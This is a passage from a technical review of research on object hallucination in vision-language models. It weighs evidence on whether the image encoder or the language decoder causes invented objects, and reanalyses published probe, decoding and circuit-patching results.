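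On AMBER, another benchmark of free descriptions, the full method lowered the share of invented objects from 9.2% to 6.4% and raised the share of present objects mentioned from 41.3% to 46.1%, so the captions probably did not improve just by naming fewer objects. These results are better evidence about captions than POPE results, and they show that changes to visual features can prevent inventions without changing the decoder's weights.

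It is less clear that the encoder was at fault. Strengthening a token can increase its influence on the decoder, so it could also help a captioner that gives good features too little weight. The subtraction is more specific to the encoder. The full method had less effect on newer models' answers to POPE's adversarial questions, raising Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy only from 86.2% to 87.4%.

### Look-alikes and expected objects

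He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?*, built a benchmark called CoSimUE to separate errors about objects that look alike from errors about objects that the scene makes likely. For the likely objects, GPT-5 listed things that often accompany those in a COCO picture, and an image generator added them, giving pairs of pictures with and without the likely object. For the look-alikes, the generator made small random changes to the picture. People checked the results and kept 502 edited images. Another 100 questions cannot be answered from the picture, such as the name of a car's owner.

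He and colleagues compared models that differed in seven aspects of their design. Stronger encoders and higher resolution reduced errors about look-alikes. Larger and better-trained language models reduced errors about expected objects, and better training of the connection between image and text helped with the unanswerable questions. Improving both the visual input and its connection to the text brought the broadest gains. This division between types of error is plausible but depends on the image generator, since an edit meant to test expectations may also leave an object that is hard to recognise. Like POPE, the benchmark uses questions, so its results may not carry over to captions.

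Wang and colleagues also changed the decoder while keeping CLIP as the encoder, and their results support the same conclusion. Besides POPE, they used AutoHallusion, a benchmark that adds or removes objects to create scenes that conflict with what a model would predict. With Llama 3.2 as the decoder, accuracy on AutoHallusion ranged only from 41.5% to 48.0% across the six encoders, and Vary scored higher than CLIP. Replacing Llama 3.2 with a Qwen2.5 decoder of similar size raised accuracy with CLIP from 44.3% to 53.2%, more than any change of encoder did. On POPE, the same change of decoder lowered the F1 score slightly, from 86.8% to 85.2%, while scores across the encoders ranged from 77.1% to 87.0%.

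The comparison included only two decoders of that size, and they differ in both training data and design. Still, the encoder mattered more for ordinary questions about what is in a picture, and the decoder mattered more for pictures that contradict expectations. If captions follow the same pattern, those written with a better encoder would still contain many of the objects that a decoder adds because they usually appear in such scenes.

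## Visual information that is encoded but not used

Replacing an encoder shows how much a captioner gains from different visual features, but not why it makes a particular mistake. When a captioner invents a sink in a kitchen, the error is an encoding failure if the features lack the evidence that would have prevented it, and a utilisation failure if they contain that evidence but the decoder writes "sink" anyway. Several recent studies conclude that utilisation failures are the main problem, but they base this mostly on errors other than invented objects.

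### How a probe separates the two

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal features while leaving the model unchanged. The simplest kind is linear. If x is the list of numbers that the encoder computes for a picture, a probe for sinks calculates

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that p is high for pictures with sinks and low for the rest. Researchers then apply the probe to new pictures that the captioner got wrong. The features probably contained the evidence if the probe is right about these pictures, and may have lacked it if the probe is wrong too.

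In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes at three points in several models: after the vision encoder, the link and the language decoder. They compared the probes with the models' written answers to multiple-choice questions. To check that the probes weren't just memorising, they also trained them on shuffled labels. The table gives the accuracies for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

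| Task | Encoder probe | Link probe | Decoder probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 98.0% | 97.5% | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| Dog breeds and bird species | 92.1% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 27.3% |
| Counting up to four | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |

The features distinguish dog breeds and bird species well, yet the written answers are mostly wrong. However, the probe learned from labelled examples of these breeds and species, whereas only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning data concerned dog breeds. The decoder may never have learned which features go with "whippet", so it might be unable to use the information they contain. Larger decoders can use more of it. In the related LLaVA-NEXT family, the 7-billion-parameter model named 31.0% of dog breeds correctly and the 34-billion-parameter model 49.4%, while the encoder probe stayed at about 90%.

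A probe can also miss information that the visual features contain. On questions about spatial relations, such as whether one object is left of another, the written answers were better than the encoder probe. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the visual features are weak, but they averaged the features over the whole picture before training the probe, which discards much of the location information. The decoder receives the features without this averaging.

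*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala et al., 2025) reports a similar problem with CLIP. Models had to identify parts of objects, such as a cat's ear. CLIP's own text network did much worse than LLaVA-1.5-13B, although both used features from the same kind of CLIP image network. Testing only CLIP would have suggested that the features contained little information about parts.

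Avoiding invented objects requires evidence that they are absent. A blurred view of a whole kitchen may contain as few signs of a sink as a clear view of an empty counter, but only the clear view rules one out. To show that a captioner invented a sink because it failed to use encoded evidence of absence, a probe must therefore reject absent sinks reliably without also rejecting many real ones.

### Wrong colours, materials and shapes

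*Encoded but Unused* gives the most detailed estimate of how often each kind of failure occurs. The researchers used 6,074 photographs and asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions such as "What is the color of the traffic light?" Each question listed 11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes as possible answers.

Their probe applies the logit lens, which turns internal states into word predictions, to the visual tokens that cover the object. At each position and layer, the lens ranks the vocabulary, and the score is

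s = competing answers ranked below the correct answer ÷ all competing answers.

If "red" ranks above nine of the ten other colours, s is 0.9. The researchers averaged the scores over the object's visual tokens to get one score per layer, then trained a logistic regression to combine the layers. They used a separate probe to test whether the model had located the object, and counted an error as a utilisation failure only if both probes gave positive results.

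Ranks worked better than probabilities. For colours in LLaVA, the rank-based probe reached an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.79 for internal confidence. The best combination of object and attribute probes reached 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

By this method, utilisation failures made up 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. The researchers also calculated lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0% to allow for mistakes by the probe. Let μ be the true share of errors in which the evidence was encoded, and q the share in which the probe found none. The researchers added noise to the object in each picture and measured this share again, giving q_noise. They assumed that the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as it does in the noisy pictures. Then q must be at least q_noise × (1 − μ), so

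μ ≥ 1 − q ÷ q_noise.

For LLaVA, q is 0.156, and the published bound implies a q_noise of about 0.69. Blurring everything except the object barely changed the probe's results, so the upper bound derived from this test is above 95% for LLaVA and rules out very little.

The assumption behind the lower bound is plausible but untested. If the features show a table but not what it is made of, the lens may still rank "wood" highly because many tables are wooden, and the probe would then find evidence that isn't there. Noise also partly hides the table, which weakens this association, so the probe might fail to find evidence more often in noisy pictures than in pictures where only the material is unclear. If it found nothing in half of the cases where the evidence was missing, LLaVA's lower bound would fall from 77.5% to 1 − 0.156 ÷ 0.5, or 69%. If it found nothing in 30% of them, the bound would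 be 48%.

Labelling conventions may also inflate the estimate. The researchers merged detailed labels into broader ones, so beige counts as white, and diamond-shaped and octagonal objects count as triangular. A model that calls a diamond-shaped sign square is therefore marked wrong. The probe was trained on the same labels, so it may predict "triangular", and the model's answer would then count as a utilisation failure even though the model used the visual information it had encoded. LLaVA got about 39% of the questions wrong, and these errors could include many such cases.

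An intervention gives some independent support for the distinction. Increasing the attention from the question to the object's visual tokens corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others. It also made 4.7% of the correct answers wrong. The higher correction rate where the probes had found evidence suggests that they detect something useful, although about three quarters of the supposed utilisation failures remained.

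Every question was about an object in the picture, and the model's errors were about its colour, material or shape. The figures for invented objects could be very different from 84.4% and 70.0%. The researchers suggest that their probe could be adapted to questions about whether an object is present, but they did not test this.

### What LLaVA's encoder recognised

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, tested whether LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder could answer questions about object presence that the full model got wrong. They took the questions from POPE's random split on COCO images. For each question, they used the similarity between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for "A photo of a [object]" to decide whether the object was present. CLIP was right on 83.01% of the questions, with a precision of 83.71% and a recall of 98.33%. They conclude that object hallucination comes mainly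 from the language decoder.

These three figures reveal which errors were in the sample. Take "present" as the positive class, as POPE does, and let m be the share of cases in which the object was present and LLaVA missed it. Then, as shares of all cases,

correct "present" verdicts = 0.9833m

all "present" verdicts = 0.9833m ÷ 0.8371 = 1.1747m

wrong "present" verdicts = 1.1747m − 0.9833m = 0.1914m

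wrong "absent" verdicts = m − 0.9833m = 0.0167m.

The wrong verdicts must add up to 1 − 0.8301 = 0.1699, so

0.2081m = 0.1699, and m = 0.817.

Missed objects therefore made up 81.7% of the cases, and invented ones made up the other 18.3%. CLIP wrongly accepted absent objects in 0.1914 × 0.817 = 15.6% of all cases, which is about 85% of the cases with invented objects.

LLaVA's ordinary results on the same test confirm this. Half of the 3,000 random questions are about objects in the image, so the published recall of 72.80% means LLaVA found 1,092 of them and missed 408. Its precision of 92.13% means it answered "yes" about 1,185 times, including about 93 times for absent objects. Missed objects therefore made up 408 of about 501 errors, or 81.4%. If "absent" had been the positive class in the CLIP test, about 82% of the errors would have been invented objects, which doesn't fit these results.

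| LLaVA's error | Approximate number | CLIP was right |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a present object | 408 | 98% |
| Affirmed an absent object | 93 | 15% |

CLIP's 83% accuracy is little better than the 81.7% it would have scored by always answering "present". It answered "present" for 98% of the missed objects but also for 85% of the absent objects, so the 98% is weak evidence of recognition. The gap between these rates shows that CLIP could distinguish present from absent objects to some extent in these cases, but much less well than its overall accuracy suggests.

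The result for invented objects goes against the published conclusion. In most cases where LLaVA answered that an absent object was present, its own image encoder, CLIP, gave the same answer when used to judge the image. If CLIP had been the classifier in a yes-or-no version of image consistency, most of these errors would have counted as consistent with the image.

This doesn't prove that they were encoding failures. CLIP's result depends on the similarity required for "present", and a stricter threshold would have rejected more absent objects, but also more present ones. The test also used CLIP's text network to read the features, and LLaVA's decoder may be able to read more from them. A probe trained on the features of individual patches would be a stronger test, ideally on POPE's adversarial questions. LLaVA affirmed about 223 absent objects on those questions by the same calculation,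 more than twice as many as on the random questions.

### Suppressing the language prior

Ren and colleagues also compared LLaVA's word probabilities with and without the image. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions averaged 1.20 for correct answers and 0.46 for wrong ones. They interpret this as evidence that the language prior dominates when LLaVA makes a mistake. But an encoding failure would explain the low divergence just as well, since uninformative visual features would also barely change the prediction.

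Uncertainty alone could also contribute to the difference. Suppose that without the image, "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If the image raises "yes" to 95%, the divergence is 0.71 bits, but if it raises "yes" only to 70%, the divergence is 0.12 bits. The uncertain answer is closer to the text-only prediction and more likely to be wrong, even though the text favours neither answer. In *NoLan*, LLaVA showed no general preference for "yes" without the image. Its precision of 47.45% and recall of 45.33% imply that it answered "yes" to about 48% of the questions. It could still have had strong priors about particular objects that cancelled out in the average.

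The method they propose, also called NoLan, pushes the prediction away from the text-only one. Before turning the decoder's scores (logits) into probabilities, it computes

new score = score with image + α × (score with image − score without image).

In the basic version, α is 1. Suppose the probability of "yes" for an absent sink is 0.8 without the image and 0.6 with it. The odds of "yes" are 4 without the image and 1.5 with it. The method changes the odds with the image to 1.5 × (1.5 ÷ 4) = 0.56, or a probability of 0.36. "No" becomes the more likely answer because the image had lowered the probability of "yes".

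A more elaborate version, NoLan-Plus, increases α when the two predictions are similar. The table shows its effect on the 3,000 random COCO questions, with error counts calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Accuracy | Absent objects affirmed | Present objects denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.3% → 87.0% | 93 → 32 | 408 → 358 |
| Qwen-VL | 84.7% → 88.1% | 50 → 52 | 408 → 305 |
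| InstructBLIP-7B | 80.7% → 85.7% | 267 → 43 | 312 → 387 |

Accuracy rose in all three models, but for different reasons. LLaVA affirmed fewer absent objects and missed fewer present ones. Qwen-VL affirmed as many absent objects as before and improved only by missing fewer present ones. InstructBLIP affirmed far fewer absent objects but missed more present ones, so part of its change was a shift towards answering "no".

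The reductions in LLaVA and InstructBLIP are consistent with a harmful language prior, but the method also makes predictions more decisive. Ordinary decoding in this comparison sampled answers according to their probabilities. If a wrong "yes" has a probability of 0.2 with the image and 0.5 without it, the basic method lowers the probability to 0.06. Sampling would then produce this error much less often, even though the language prior did not favour "yes". A comparison with decoding that always chooses the more probable answer would separate the two effects.

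Results on longer answers are less clear. On MMHal-Bench, which has 96 questions about several kinds of hallucination, NoLan-Plus lowered LLaVA's hallucination rate from 76% to 68%. That is about eight fewer faulty answers, which is within the margin of error for such a small test.

### Circuits that favour invented objects

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the parts of a decoder that produce object hallucinations. They tested five models on 1,000 adversarial POPE questions each. They compared cases in which models correctly denied that an absent object was present with cases in which they said one was present, so the errors they studied are invented objects.

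Their method, activation patching, runs the model three times. The first run uses the normal image. The second adds enough noise to the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance. The third repeats the noisy run but restores one component, an attention or feed-forward block in a single layer, to its output from the normal run. If Δ is the score of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one, the component's effect is

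effect = Δ(noisy run with the component restored) − Δ(noisy run).

Liu and colleagues assigned a component to the "grounding pathway" if its effect was clearly larger when the model answered correctly, and to the "hallucination pathway" if its effect was clearly larger when the model invented an object. Each of the five models had 26 to 48 such components and contained both pathways. The arrangement was broadly similar across models, though the layer-by-layer details differed. Hallucination components were mostly in the early layers and at the ends of the network, and grounding components were mostly in the middle and later layers.

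Restoring a grounding component usually moved the answer towards the truth when the model had been right, and towards the invented object when it had been wrong. Liu and colleagues infer that visual evidence was present in the wrong cases and that the language prior had redirected these components. But the method itself partly produces this reversal, because restored components tend to move the noisy run towards the model's normal answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. Suppose Δ is 0 in the noisy run and a component always carries half of the model's preference. Restoring the component adds 1 to Δ if the normal run has a Δ of 2, and subtracts 1 if the normal run has a Δ of −2.

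The reversal would also occur if the encoder failed. If the encoder mistakes a towel for a cat, a component that accurately passes on visual information will favour "cat". The normal and noisy runs differ only in their visual tokens, so the wrong answers depended at least partly on the image. The study tested only components in the language model and did not separately check whether the encoder's features were correct.

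Liu and colleagues tested whether the hallucination pathway causes errors by reducing the output of its components, usually to a half or a quarter. The share of absent objects that the models said were present fell by 40% to 76%, while accuracy fell by at most two points. Suppressing the same number of random components produced no such reduction, and switching off the grounding pathway reduced accuracy to chance.

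The almost unchanged accuracy means that the models missed more present objects. If half the questions concern present objects, as in POPE, then

share of present objects denied = 2 × (1 − accuracy) − share of absent objects affirmed.

The table shows the published results analyzed this way. The last column is d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes present objects from absent ones.

| Model | Absent objects affirmed | Present objects denied | d′ |
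|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% → 4.0% | 15.2% → 21.6% | 2.4 → 2.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 5.0% → 3.0% | 18.0% → 20.0% | 2.6 → 2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4% → 4.4% | 12.0% → 26.4% | 2.1 → 2.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6% → 5.6% | 7.6% → 21.6% | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5% → 9.0% | 8.5% → 15.4% | 2.4 → 2.4 |

The suppressed components affect how often models say that absent objects are present, but suppressing them mainly made the models say "no" more often. It hardly improved their ability to tell whether an object was there, measured by d′, which should have risen substantially if the components had been overriding clear visual evidence.

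A general shift towards "no" doesn't fully explain the effect of suppression. On AMBER, where the correct answer to every question in this test was "no", the same suppression reduced errors about whether objects were present by 10% to 42% in four of the five models. Errors about attributes fell noticeably in only two. Attribute errors may therefore have partly different causes from invented objects, which is another reason not to apply the estimates from *Encoded but Unused* to invented objects.

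### Decoders that compensate for weak features

The division between encoding and utilisation assumes that the encoder does the seeing and the decoder only uses the result. Takishita and colleagues found that decoders can also do some of the visual processing. They selected 567 images, most of them of animals and the rest of people, in which annotators had outlined 2,840 body parts. They then used the logit lens to measure how highly each decoder ranked the correct name of a part at the visual tokens that covered it:

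score = 1 − log(rank) ÷ log(vocabulary size).

First place scores 1. With a vocabulary of 32,000 words, tenth place scores 0.78 and hundredth place scores 0.56. The three larger models (two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and a related model, BakLLaVA) averaged about 0.8 or higher.

Recognising part of an object usually requires context, since a patch of fur could belong to an ear or a tail. The researchers removed this context by blocking attention between the part and the rest of the image. Blocking attention only in the decoder lowered the scores slightly, so the encoder had already supplied most of what was needed. Blocking it in both the encoder and the decoder lowered the scores sharply. When the researchers blocked it only in the encoder, the decoder recovered much of the loss.

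The recovery depended on the size of the decoder and on which encoder layers lost their context. With the last six of CLIP's 24 layers blocked, LLaVA-1.5-13B recovered almost completely, but the 7-billion-parameter models did not. With more layers blocked, the names of parts became readable only in later layers of the 13-billion-parameter decoder, possibly because it needed extra layers to rebuild the missing context. No decoder recovered fully when the first six encoder layers were blocked, probably because those layers extract basic visual features that the decoder can't reconstruct.

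The probe in *Encoded but Unused* reads visual tokens inside the language decoder, so some of the evidence it finds may have become readable only through the decoder's processing. This makes it harder to tell whether the encoder or the decoder caused an error. An error can count as a utilisation failure even though a better encoder would have supplied the evidence earlier and more clearly. Conversely, a probe on the encoder's output may find too little evidence for an object that the decoder could still recognise from its surroundings.

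Compensation may also carry a risk that this experiment could not measure, because every part it tested was present in the image. Context helps a decoder identify a cat's ear from the rest of the cat, but it can also lead the decoder to name a sink in a kitchen that has none. Takishita and colleagues excluded images in which a model still named the main object after they had masked it completely. A study of invented objects would need to keep such images and test whether decoders that compensate well for weak features also infer more absent objects.
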